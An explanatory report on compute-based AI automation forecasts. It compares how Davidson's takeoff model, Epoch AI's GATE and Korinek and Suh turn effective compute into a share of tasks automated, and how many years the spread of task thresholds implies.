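# Why automation may arrive gradually: how the compute needed to automate work differs from task to task

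## What does it mean for a task to have a compute threshold?

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from computing power. AI systems have tended to improve as developers used more computation to build and run them, so a forecaster can estimate how much computation an ability requires and when developers will be able to afford it. Some forecasters make these estimates separately for every task in the economy. A task's compute threshold is the amount of computation at which AI becomes able to do it. If the thresholds are close together, AI goes quickly from doing a little of the world's work to doing all of it. If they are many factors of ten apart, AI takes over tasks gradually, and the last tasks may be automated decades after the first.

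In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) pictured human abilities as a landscape and computer performance as water rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memorization lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Moravec wrote that the water had begun to flood the lowlands half a century earlier, displacing human calculators and record clerks, and that it had since reached the foothills and at its current pace would cover the peaks within another half century.

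In the compute version of this picture, a point's height is the computation AI needs to do that task. The water level is the computation available to developers, which most models take to be the computation behind the largest AI system so far. If area represents economic value, the share of the map under water is the share of work AI can do. Because the water level doubles repeatedly, it makes sense to mark heights in factors of ten. The pace of automation depends as much on the terrain as on the water. A steady rise covers a plain almost at once, because the tasks there need similar amounts of computation, but it takes a long time to cover a mountain range, where the requirements vary widely.

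Moravec roughly estimated how much computing power several computer vision tasks needed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Tracking a white line on a mottled background took 1 MIPS, following a road took 100, sensing three-dimensional space coarsely took about 1,000, and finding objects in clutter took 10,000. Even within this one field, the requirements varied by a factor of 10,000.

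### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, that a computer performs. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so four orders of magnitude are a factor of 10,000.

Developers use FLOP in two ways. Training compute builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well on its training data. Inference compute runs the finished model on a task. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost, because a trained model can be copied without training again, and inference as a cost that recurs with every use.

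Developers can trade training compute for inference compute, up to a point. A model that reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can match a larger model that answers immediately. In *GATE*, one to two orders of magnitude of extra inference replace about one order of magnitude of training. At the less favorable rate, a model trained on 10³⁰ FLOP and allowed a hundred times the usual inference performs like one trained on 10³¹. This substitution works for only a few orders of magnitude, after which developers need a larger training run.

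Raw FLOP counts leave out the quality of the algorithms. A better algorithm gets more out of each operation, and the estimates that *GATE* collects have the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halving every 8 to 16 months. Effective compute corrects for this. It is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to some base year. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, breaks it into three factors:

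effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run, a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the algorithms are ten times as efficient as in the base year. The run uses 10²⁵ physical FLOP, equivalent to 10²⁶ effective FLOP. Some years later the developer spends $1 billion on a run, a dollar buys twice as many FLOP, and the algorithms are five times as efficient as in the first run. Physical compute has grown twentyfold, while effective compute has grown a hundredfold (10 × 2 × 5), to 10²⁸ FLOP.

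*GATE* acknowledges that reducing all progress to one number, effective compute, has drawbacks. Some techniques reduce the compute AI needs for tasks it can already do without enabling new ones, while a new design may enable new tasks without making existing ones more efficient. Effective compute counts both as the same kind of gain. It also leaves out data, which may be scarce for particular tasks, and the training steps that have to happen one after another however many chips a developer owns. A real task could therefore be automated somewhat earlier or later than its threshold suggests.

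### What counts as a task, and as doing it

Jobs are too broad a unit for assigning compute thresholds, and so are most of the duties in a job description. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work down into "atomistic tasks". For example, O\*NET, a database of occupations, lists teaching as one task of an economist. Korinek and Suh divide it into smaller tasks, including recalling theories, preparing slides, interpreting students' questions, grading problem sets and reading faces. These may need very different amounts of computation.

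Dividing work this finely also answers the objection that technology keeps creating new tasks, so there is no fixed set to automate. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old atomistic tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems is a new occupation, but its parts (deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result, judging whether to try again) are all old. The reply is reasonable, but atomistic tasks are much harder to list and measure than the entries in O\*NET.

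Davidson analyzes only cognitive tasks, defined broadly as any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, so a plumber's work includes some cognitive tasks. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020.

Being able to do a task also needs a definition, since a laboratory demonstration is far from a product. Davidson counts AI as able to do a task if it could do it "readily", meaning that organizations would profit from reorganizing their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating the task also requires enough inference compute to replace everyone who does it. The difference can be large. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Matthew Barnett imagined that software as capable and efficient as the human brain had appeared that year. All the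 world's AI hardware could have run at most about 10 million such AI workers, compared with a human labor force of about 3 billion.

A task's compute threshold is the effective compute at which AI becomes able to do it. Authors differ on which compute they mean. Korinek and Suh count inference compute, the operations a machine needs to carry out the task. Davidson counts the compute used to train the model, and *GATE* combines the two. All of them assume that AI could do the task given enough compute. Davidson explicitly assumes that with some amount of compute, perhaps enormous, and a few years to experiment, the experts of 2020 could have used the ideas they already had to train an AI able to do all cognitive work. Someone who thinks that certain tasks require an idea nobody has had yet will not accept that those tasks have such a threshold.

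### Uncertainty about one threshold is not variation between tasks

The best-known forecasts based on compute use a single threshold rather than a different one for each task. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates the compute needed, with 2020 algorithms, to train one model that would count as transformative AI (TAI), meaning that running many copies of it would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra drew six estimates from biology and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's summary lists them as follows.

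| Anchor | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one human brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: a model with as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

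The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. It is up to about 17 minutes in the short case, up to about 12 days in the medium case, and up to decades in the long case. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

The rows are competing answers to one question, and the top and bottom answers differ by thirteen orders of magnitude. Cotra did not mean that some work would be automated at 10²⁸ FLOP and other work at 10⁴¹.

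Barnett's estimate has the same form. It centers on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If the distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the requirement lies between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵. The estimate also concerns a single event, in practice the first year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. In May 2023, after allowing for delays such as regulation, Barnett put the median date at 2045 and the single most likely year at 2029. The gap between those dates reflects uncertainty about when the event will happen, not how long it will take.

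Two imaginary forecasters make the difference plain.

- Ann is certain that every task has the same threshold, but thinks it could lie anywhere from 10²⁸ to 10³⁶ FLOP.
- Ben is certain that the easiest task needs 10²⁸ FLOP and the hardest 10³⁶, with the rest spread evenly over the orders of magnitude between.

Ann expects automation to arrive in a jump but cannot name the decade. Ben expects a long climb through eight tenfold increases in compute, and could draw up a timetable if he knew how fast compute would grow. Asked what share of tasks AI will be able to do at 10³² FLOP, both answer half. Ann means there is an even chance that AI will be able to do all of the tasks or none of them, while Ben means that it will be able to do half of them. A chart of expected automation against compute would show the same line for both, which is probably why people so often confuse the two ideas.

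Nobody fully holds Ann's view, because AI already does some tasks and not others. Cotra thought that models trained with short horizons could probably automate, or make far more efficient, more than 5% of economically valuable labor, such as customer service and routine coding. People still disagree about how much of the work, by economic value, has similar compute thresholds near the top of the range.

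A forecaster can be unsure where the range of compute thresholds lies and also expect the range to be wide. Davidson estimates the two separately, reusing Cotra's distribution for the compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The width is captured by the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute AGI needs than AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks by value. Davidson's best guess for this gap is four orders of magnitude, with a plausible range of one to eight.

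The two quantities still constrain each other. If AGI needs only two orders of magnitude more compute than the largest training run so far, and today's AI falls short of the 20% mark, the gap must be smaller than two orders of magnitude. Davidson's simulations exclude combinations that violate this constraint, which lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to about 3.3. Evidence that AGI is close is therefore also some evidence that compute thresholds differ less between tasks than they appear to.

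If the compute thresholds for different tasks are spread widely, AI will not become able to do everything at once. By the time it can do the last task, it will have been able to do most of the others for some time. How long depends on both the spread of the thresholds and how fast effective compute grows. If growth is fast enough, the interval can be short even when the thresholds span many orders of magnitude.

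### Where the idea comes from

The single threshold is the older idea. I. J. Good, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil all expected machines to match human intelligence once they had about as much computing power as the brain. In 1976 Moravec estimated that computer vision had 1.6 million times less processing power than the human visual cortex, a gap that, as *GATE* recounts, would take about 40 years of hardware progress to close. His 1998 article contains both ideas, since alongside the landscape it gives a single figure for the whole brain, 100 million MIPS. Moravec got this figure by multiplying the computation needed to imitate the retina (1,000 MIPS) by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. Cotra's anchors are based more on that calculation than on the landscape.

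The idea also draws on a branch of growth economics that treats production as a collection of tasks. In the models of Joseph Zeira (1998) and of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2018), on which Korinek and Suh build, people can do every task, while machines can do only the automated ones. Progress moves the boundary between automated tasks and the rest. Compute is a measurable quantity that could explain why that boundary moves.

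In 2023, Davidson combined the two lines of work by turning Cotra's threshold into a range, with a lower and an upper end, and simulating the economy between them. In 2024, Korinek and Suh gave a general description of "tasks in compute space", which allows the compute that tasks require to have no upper limit. *GATE* adopted Davidson's gap between the two ends in 2025, but measures it from the point at which automation starts to rise above its present level. In *GATE*, the size of this gap mainly determines whether advanced AI arrives abruptly or over many decades.

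## How do models turn compute into a share of tasks automated?

The size of the gap fixes only the start and end points of automation. To calculate how much work AI can do in between, a model needs a function that converts the available effective compute into a share of tasks. The functions in Davidson, *GATE*, and Korinek and Suh differ most in how they treat the hardest tasks. Only Korinek and Suh allow for the possibility that some tasks can never be automated.

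### Davidson: a line between two points

Davidson's best-guess scenario assumes that AI trained with 10³² effective FLOP can do 20% of cognitive tasks and that AI trained with 10³⁶ can do all of them. Both figures are based on 2020 algorithms. The model interpolates between these points, according to *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, an online summary of the work. If the share rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be 40% at 10³³, 60% at 10³⁴ and 80% at 10³⁵.

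The upper point comes from the same method as Cotra's biological anchors, and so does the corresponding figure in GATE, as *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) points out. The lower point is the upper point minus the gap, so widening the gap while the upper point stays fixed makes the first tasks easier to automate without changing the last ones. People who say that compute thresholds vary widely may mean that the hardest tasks are very hard, so automation finishes later, or that the easiest are very easy, so it starts sooner.

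Davidson calls the 20% mark fairly arbitrary. Five percent seemed too low because a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, could be enough to reach it, and 50% seemed too high because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. The curve also has to cover shares below 20%. Davidson estimated from the size of the AI market that 2023 systems could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, and in the simulation investment speeds up once the share reaches about 6%. Research on AI hardware and software has a separate curve with somewhat lower compute requirements. By the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the wider economy, it may already have automated, say, 40% of the tasks in this research.

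### GATE: a formula with three settings

*GATE* uses an explicit formula.

| Effective compute *C* | Share of tasks AI can do, *f*(*C*) |
|---|---|
| At most *T*/10^Δ | *f*₀ |
| Between *T*/10^Δ and *T* | *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × [log *C* − log(*T*/10^Δ)] / [log *T* − log(*T*/10^Δ)] |
| Above *T* | 1 |

The terms mean the following.

- *C* is the effective compute in the largest training run, plus an allowance for extra computation when the model runs.
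- *f*₀ is the share of tasks that AI can already do at the start.
- *T* is the effective compute needed for full automation, here of essentially all labor tasks in the economy. Davidson's upper point covers cognitive tasks only.
- Δ is the gap in orders of magnitude, so automation starts to rise when compute reaches *T*/10^Δ.

The fraction in the middle row measures how far compute has risen from *T*/10^Δ toward *T*, in orders of magnitude. It equals 0 at *T*/10^Δ and 1 at *T*. With base-ten logarithms its denominator is Δ, so each tenfold increase in compute within this range adds (1 − *f*₀)/Δ to the share of tasks automated. Statisticians call such thresholds log-uniform, meaning that each order of magnitude contains the same share of tasks.

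Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks at the start, which leaves 80 percentage points to automate. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds 20 points if the gap is four orders of magnitude, or 10 points if it is eight.

*GATE* sets the starting share of tasks automated, *f*₀, by matching compute spending as a fraction of total output in the model to the real-world fraction, rather than by counting tasks. An error elsewhere in the model, for example in how easily one task substitutes for another, would therefore distort *f*₀ too.

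Comparing gaps between models is also risky because the models can start from different shares. If Davidson's straight line continued downward at the same slope, it would reach zero at 10³¹ FLOP. A gap of four orders of magnitude in Davidson's model would then be a gap of five in a version of GATE that starts near zero, even though both describe the same thresholds.

### Korinek and Suh: a distribution that may never end

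Korinek and Suh model tasks as a distribution over complexity, which they prefer to measure as inference compute. Φ(*i*) is the share of tasks with complexity *i* or less. An automation index *I*, which grows exponentially, marks the most complex task that machines can do. The share of tasks that machines can automate is then Φ(*I*), and how quickly it rises as *I* grows depends on the shape of Φ.

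In one version, task complexity has a maximum, on the grounds that the human brain has finite computing capacity and people cannot do tasks that exceed it. The version that Korinek and Suh simulate is log-uniform, so it gives the same straight line as GATE, and automation proceeds at a constant pace until it finishes on a definite date.

The other version sets no maximum on task complexity. Complexity follows a Pareto distribution, the long-tailed curve that economists often use for wealth, and the share of tasks still left to people is *i*^(−λ), where a larger λ means a thinner tail. Each tenfold increase in compute automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so the share left to people approaches zero but never reaches it. If that fraction is half and people start with 80% of tasks, they keep 40% after one tenfold increase, 20% after two and 5% after four.

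The two shapes affect wages very differently. In Korinek and Suh's model, producing anything requires some of every task, and displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. While capital (machines, including computers) is plentiful and labor is scarce, workers earn more than the machines that could replace them. They lose this premium once the automated share of tasks exceeds capital's share of the combined stock of capital and labor. That happens at 50% automation if the economy has equal amounts of capital and labor, and at about 91% if it has ten times as much capital as labor.

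If task complexity has a maximum, automation must eventually reach it. At full automation, the wage falls to what an equivalent amount of capital earns, however much people save. In a simulation that reaches full automation in 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do the last task.

With an endless tail, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages can keep rising as long as machines take over less than about 18% of the remaining tasks each year, which is also the rate at which capital can grow in the long run. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, the automation rate is 1% a year and wages grow by about 2%. If the tail is so thin that the rate exceeds 18%, wages collapse even though some tasks always remain unautomated. If production also needs an input in fixed supply,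 such as land or minerals, wages end up equal to the return on capital however thick the tail is.

A fourth scenario mixes the two distributions, so that AI takes over many tasks quickly but a long tail of tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then recover after about nine years, when enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again. Korinek and Suh suggest that the tail might be tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as some of the work of judges and priests. More compute would not lift those restrictions, so at the far end of the distribution "complexity" may no longer measure the compute needed to automate a task.

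### How much a thin upper tail changes

The last few percent of tasks can account for a large share of the tenfold increases in compute needed for full automation. The table below compares four imaginary economies in which AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² effective FLOP. The first two use the straight line. In the third, 96% of tasks have thresholds of at most 10³⁶ FLOP, as in the first economy, but the last 4% are spread evenly over the next four orders of magnitude. The fourth has the Pareto tail described above, so half of the remaining tasks become automatable with each tenfold increase in compute.

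| Effective FLOP | Even, gap of 4 | Even, gap of 8 | Thin upper tail | Endless tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10³³ | 40% | 30% | 39% | 60% |
| 10³⁴ | 60% | 40% | 58% | 80% |
| 10³⁵ | 80% | 50% | 77% | 90% |
| 10³⁶ | 100% | 60% | 96% | 95% |
| 10³⁸ | 100% | 80% | 98% | 98.8% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

The thin tail lowers the share of tasks automated at 10³³ FLOP by only one percentage point, but it multiplies the compute needed for full automation by 10,000. No plausible measurement of AI's abilities could detect a one-point difference, so we can learn very little from early automation about how hard the last tasks are.

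By Davidson's definition, the second and third economies have the same gap between the compute needed to automate 20% and 100% of tasks, eight orders of magnitude. Yet at 10³⁶ FLOP, people still do 40% of tasks in one and only 4% in the other. Forecasting full automation therefore requires estimating how much compute the most demanding tasks take, but that estimate is largely unnecessary for forecasting when AI will do most work. How much those tasks matter economically depends on whether the rest of the economy can do without them.

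### Running compute blurs each threshold

So far each task has had a sharp threshold. Because extra inference can partly replace training, a model that falls somewhat short can still do the task, at a higher cost each time. *GATE* represents this with a running cost for each task:

running cost of a task = max(1, compute the task needs / compute in the largest training run)^*m* × minimum running cost

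A task's training requirement is the training compute at which a model can do the task with the least runtime compute. If the largest training run meets that requirement, the first factor is 1 and the task takes this minimum runtime compute, which rises exponentially from the easiest tasks to the hardest. If the training run falls short, the runtime compute needed rises with the shortfall raised to the power *m*, up to a cap. In GATE, *m* ranges from 1 to 2 and sets how much extra runtime compute makes up for a shortfall in training compute.

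In the economy with an even gap of four, a largest training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, *m* = 2 and a cap of 100, AI can do 60% of tasks at the minimum cost. A task that needs about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP costs ten times its minimum, and one that needs 10³⁵ costs a hundred times. AI can't do harder tasks until someone trains a larger model. It can therefore do 80% of tasks in principle, but a quarter of those cost more than their minimum. If *m* is 1, the same cap covers a shortfall of two orders of magnitude instead of one, so the same model could do every task in the economy at a high enough price.

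The extra runtime compute matters because it requires more chips. Hardware that could replace 1,000 workers on a task when AI runs on the minimum compute could replace only ten if it needed a hundred times as much. AI may therefore be able to do a task well before it is economical to use, and a larger training run then makes it cheap. As a result, the single training compute threshold for a task becomes a range spanning one or two orders of magnitude.

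Because GATE applies the same exchange rate and cap to every task, extra running compute lowers all thresholds equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. This is a strong simplification because, as *GATE* notes, combining many attempts works best when a computer can check the answers. If mathematics and programming gain several orders of magnitude this way and hard-to-check work gains almost none, extra running compute widens the gaps between thresholds.

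As an example of trading running compute for training compute, Davidson cites OpenAI's finding that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson also expects running compute to be abundant by the time it matters, since a world able to carry out a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP could run roughly 10 trillion copies of the trained model. A developer could stop training at 10³⁴ FLOP and use some of that running compute to make up the difference. Davidson guesses that this could lower the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more.

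In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of Davidson's report objected that the model had this trade switched off by default, even though developers would almost certainly make it and the results were very sensitive to it. The reviewer analyzed the trade and estimated its limit at about three orders of magnitude. The economist Ben Golub, in a review of GATE published by Epoch AI, found its account of the trade unclear. In GATE, larger models do complex tasks more cheaply, but the largest models usually cost the most per token (a word or piece of a word). Golub reasoned that GATE could be right only if larger models need fewer tokens because they solve problems more directly, and asked for that argument to be made explicitly and quantitatively.

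### What the curves assume

None of these curves is based on measurements of how much compute real tasks need. The modelers chose shapes that are easy to work with, and *GATE* says that it uses a straight line for convenience and could accept any other curve. The shapes also reflect several assumptions about the world.

One assumption is that the list of tasks stays the same. Automation might create new work, and Golub's review gives the example of taking part in medical trials of AI-developed drugs. Golub wanted GATE to discuss how ignoring such work affects its main predictions. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs recombine old atomistic tasks, but this deals with only part of the problem, because the amount the economy spends on each task changes even if the tasks don't. Davidson's reviewer pointed to machine translation, which may have an artificially low value today because it became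 so cheap. As a check, the reviewer suggested running the model with tasks weighted by their value in 2000 or 2010 instead of 2020, which might give a noticeably different curve.

The curves also put all tasks in a single, fixed order of difficulty, so an AI that can do a task at the 60% mark can do everything below it. *GATE* lists this among its limitations. Economic incentives in the model can affect when automation happens but not which tasks come first, whereas real developers can target work that pays well. A single scale also leaves out the difference between physical and cognitive work, which *GATE* describes as especially important given how slowly AI has progressed in the physical world.

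Algorithmic progress raises a similar difficulty. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing benchmark results, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work needs. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities, particularly where a computer can check the results, as in software and mathematics. A single scale cannot represent algorithmic progress of that kind, because it would lower some thresholds a great deal and others hardly at all.

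Only compute and algorithms move AI along these curves. Davidson suggests that a fuller model might have a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or better data. Hardware may also limit training compute. *GATE* cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. If runs stalled at 10³⁰ FLOP, algorithms would need to be a million times as efficient as those of 2020 to reach Davidson's upper point.

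Progress could also come in jumps. Davidson's reviewer thought that a new technique might push AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years. The reviewer's example of a qualitative change that efficiency figures do not capture was chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, and warned that the assumed functional forms "could just be completely off", but still considered the report close to the best that this method could produce.

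Davidson's curve and GATE's are both built to reach 100% automation. Simulations based on them can estimate when full automation would happen if the assumptions hold, but they aren't evidence that it will happen. Korinek and Suh's endless tail shows how much the results depend on this choice.

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts that do not represent the organization's views. It recommends using the model for broad qualitative patterns because the numbers are much less reliable. Users can give the model several possible curves with a probability for each, and the simulated investors then revise their beliefs as automation proceeds. Golub's most serious criticism concerns a later step, in which GATE assumes a fixed degree of complementarity between people and AI to turn automated tasks into output. That degree may change, since an AI that makes experienced workers more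 valuable today may supervise or replace them later. Golub still valued having the assumptions written down as formulas, which gave critics "a starting point to argue about".

### Is effective compute really one number?

The horizontal axis of these curves relies on a single figure for algorithmic efficiency, which works only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. If the proportion saved grows with the size of the run, the figure depends on the size of the run used to measure it.

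Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that it does grow. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They varied parts of a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and of its training, such as the optimizer and the way the network encodes word positions, to see how much compute each improvement saved. Together, these improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. When they added other improvements from the literature, they could still explain less than a factor of 100 at small scale.

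Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale. This is a long extrapolation, since none of the networks they trained had more than about 29 million parameters.

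Davidson's reviewer had made the same objection using results from speech recognition. There, performance improved with compute at a steeper rate for Transformers than for LSTMs, which gives the following rule for runs that perform equally well:

LSTM compute / *C*₀ = (Transformer compute / *C*₀)^1.18

*C*₀, about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, is the amount of compute at which the two designs are equally efficient. Using the Transformer instead of the LSTM is equivalent to having about ten times as much compute in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 1,400 times as much in a run of 10³⁶ FLOP. Someone who measured the benefit at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumed it stayed constant would underestimate it by a factor of roughly 150 at the top of Davidson's range. The reviewer calculated that with three such changes still to come, the error would grow to a factor of several million.

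This affects the spread of thresholds as well as the date, so a gap that looks wide with one generation of algorithms may be considerably narrower with a later one. A constant improvement lowers every threshold by the same factor, which leaves the gap in orders of magnitude unchanged. Under the reviewer's rule, thresholds of 10³² and 10³⁶ FLOP for the older design become about 10²⁹·⁹ and 10³³·³ for the newer one, narrowing the gap from four orders of magnitude to 3.4. Three changes of the same size would narrow it from four to about 2.4.

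However, developers benefit from scale-dependent progress only if they build larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms may reflect compute budgets that grew about fourfold a year. If researchers had invented nothing after the Transformer but budgets had kept growing, algorithms would still seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, but not when compared with the first Transformer. If budgets stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop too. The thresholds would be closer together, but AI would also approach them more slowly.

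The size of these effects remains unclear. *GATE* acknowledges that its single measure ignores differences across scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which relates models' capabilities to their training compute, assumes for its main estimates that algorithmic progress gives the same benefit at every scale and leaves the alternative to future work. Cunningham and colleagues make the same assumption in their calculations. They note that capabilities have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute across many orders of magnitude, but that this pattern need not carry over to algorithms if their benefits depend on scale. They ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency from training runs of several sizes to settle the question.

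## How many years would separate the first tasks from the last?

A single division turns a spread of thresholds into a length of time:

years to cross = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Forecasters usually state growth as a yearly multiple, and the base-ten logarithm of that multiple is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. For effective compute, doubling every year is 0.30 orders of magnitude per year, fivefold growth is 0.70, and twelvefold growth is 1.08. In these units, the gains from software efficiency, chip performance per dollar and spending can be added together.

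If the compute needed to automate different tasks is spread log-uniformly over ten orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 10% of tasks. About nine years then separate the first task from the last if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and 33 years if it only doubles each year. Davidson measures the effective FLOP gap from the 20% mark to full automation. AI reaches 20% here after two orders of magnitude, so the gap is eight orders of magnitude, the top of the range Davidson considers plausible.

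Growth could also slow partway. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year for five years and then only doubles each year. The first five years cover 5.4 orders of magnitude and automate 54% of tasks, or about 11% of all tasks a year. The pace then drops to 3% a year, so the remaining 46% take another 15 years. An observer extrapolating from the first five years might have expected the rest to take only four or five.

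| Growth of effective compute | Spread of 4 | Spread of 8 | Spread of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelvefold a year throughout | 3.7 years | 7.4 years | 9.3 years |
| Twelvefold for five years, then doubling each year | 3.7 years | 13.7 years | 20.3 years |
| Doubling each year throughout | 13.3 years | 26.7 years | 33.3 years |

The slowdown doesn't affect the narrowest spread, because AI can do every task before the five years of fast growth end, but it more than doubles the time needed for the widest. If two of the five fast years have already passed when compute reaches the easiest tasks, AI automates only 32% of tasks before the slowdown, and a spread of ten takes more than 25 years to cross.

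### How fast effective compute is growing

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold (0.70 orders of magnitude) a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth and better chips for the rest. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 5.2-fold a year.

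Better algorithms add to this, but estimates of how much vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running leading models at a fixed level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. When it looked only at open models, to control for the effects of competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware, it found that the efficiency of running models improved about threefold a year (0.48 orders of magnitude). For pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the published estimates in 2026 and found that efficiency grows several-fold each year.

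Fivefold yearly growth in compute, multiplied by threefold yearly progress in software, gives fifteenfold growth a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. The worked example uses a twelvefold rate because it combines the same software estimate with an older figure of fourfold growth in compute.

A much higher estimate, 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. It estimates how quickly the smallest training run that reaches each level of capability has shrunk, then averages the rates using subjective weights. If the compute needed for new abilities fell at that rate too, effective compute would cross ten orders of magnitude in about four years. With the slowest estimate that *GATE* collects, a halving of required compute every 16 months, the crossing would take about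 eleven years at today's growth in physical compute.

The high figure probably overstates progress toward abilities that no AI has yet. A developer catching up knows the goal is achievable and can often train on the output of a model that has already reached it. The first developer to reach a new ability has neither advantage. Still, even for a fixed spread of thresholds, the disagreement about software progress changes the answer by more than a factor of two.

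### How long fast growth can last

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* compared the fourfold annual growth in training compute with the slower peak growth rates of mobile phone adoption (twofold), solar installation (1.5-fold) and human genome sequencing (3.3-fold). It examined four possible limits on this growth: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and the delays that accumulate inside a training run. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that growth could continue to the end of the decade. The largest models would then use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025 and require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

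Beyond that, the size of the economy limits how far compute can grow. Tamay Besiroglu, a former Epoch AI forecaster who co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, discussed this limit with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025. Training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude in about a decade, and he thought perhaps three or four more remained before data centers, power plants and chip factories would absorb a sizable fraction of world output. At fivefold growth a year, that would take four to six years.

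Growth in compute may slow earlier because larger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long developers wait between planning a project and deploying the model. Renting chips causes almost no delay, buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, so investors who want to see returns before paying for the next step have to wait longer each time.

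OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times it would take until about 2035, which implies average growth of about 50% a year. The effect of longer lead times could be half as large, according to the article. Developers can sometimes build much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center in 122 days.

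The leading companies' spending had not visibly slowed by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of findings, reports that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while chip supply grows 2.5-fold, their share of the world's AI compute doubles every year. A share that starts at 1% would reach 100% in under seven years.

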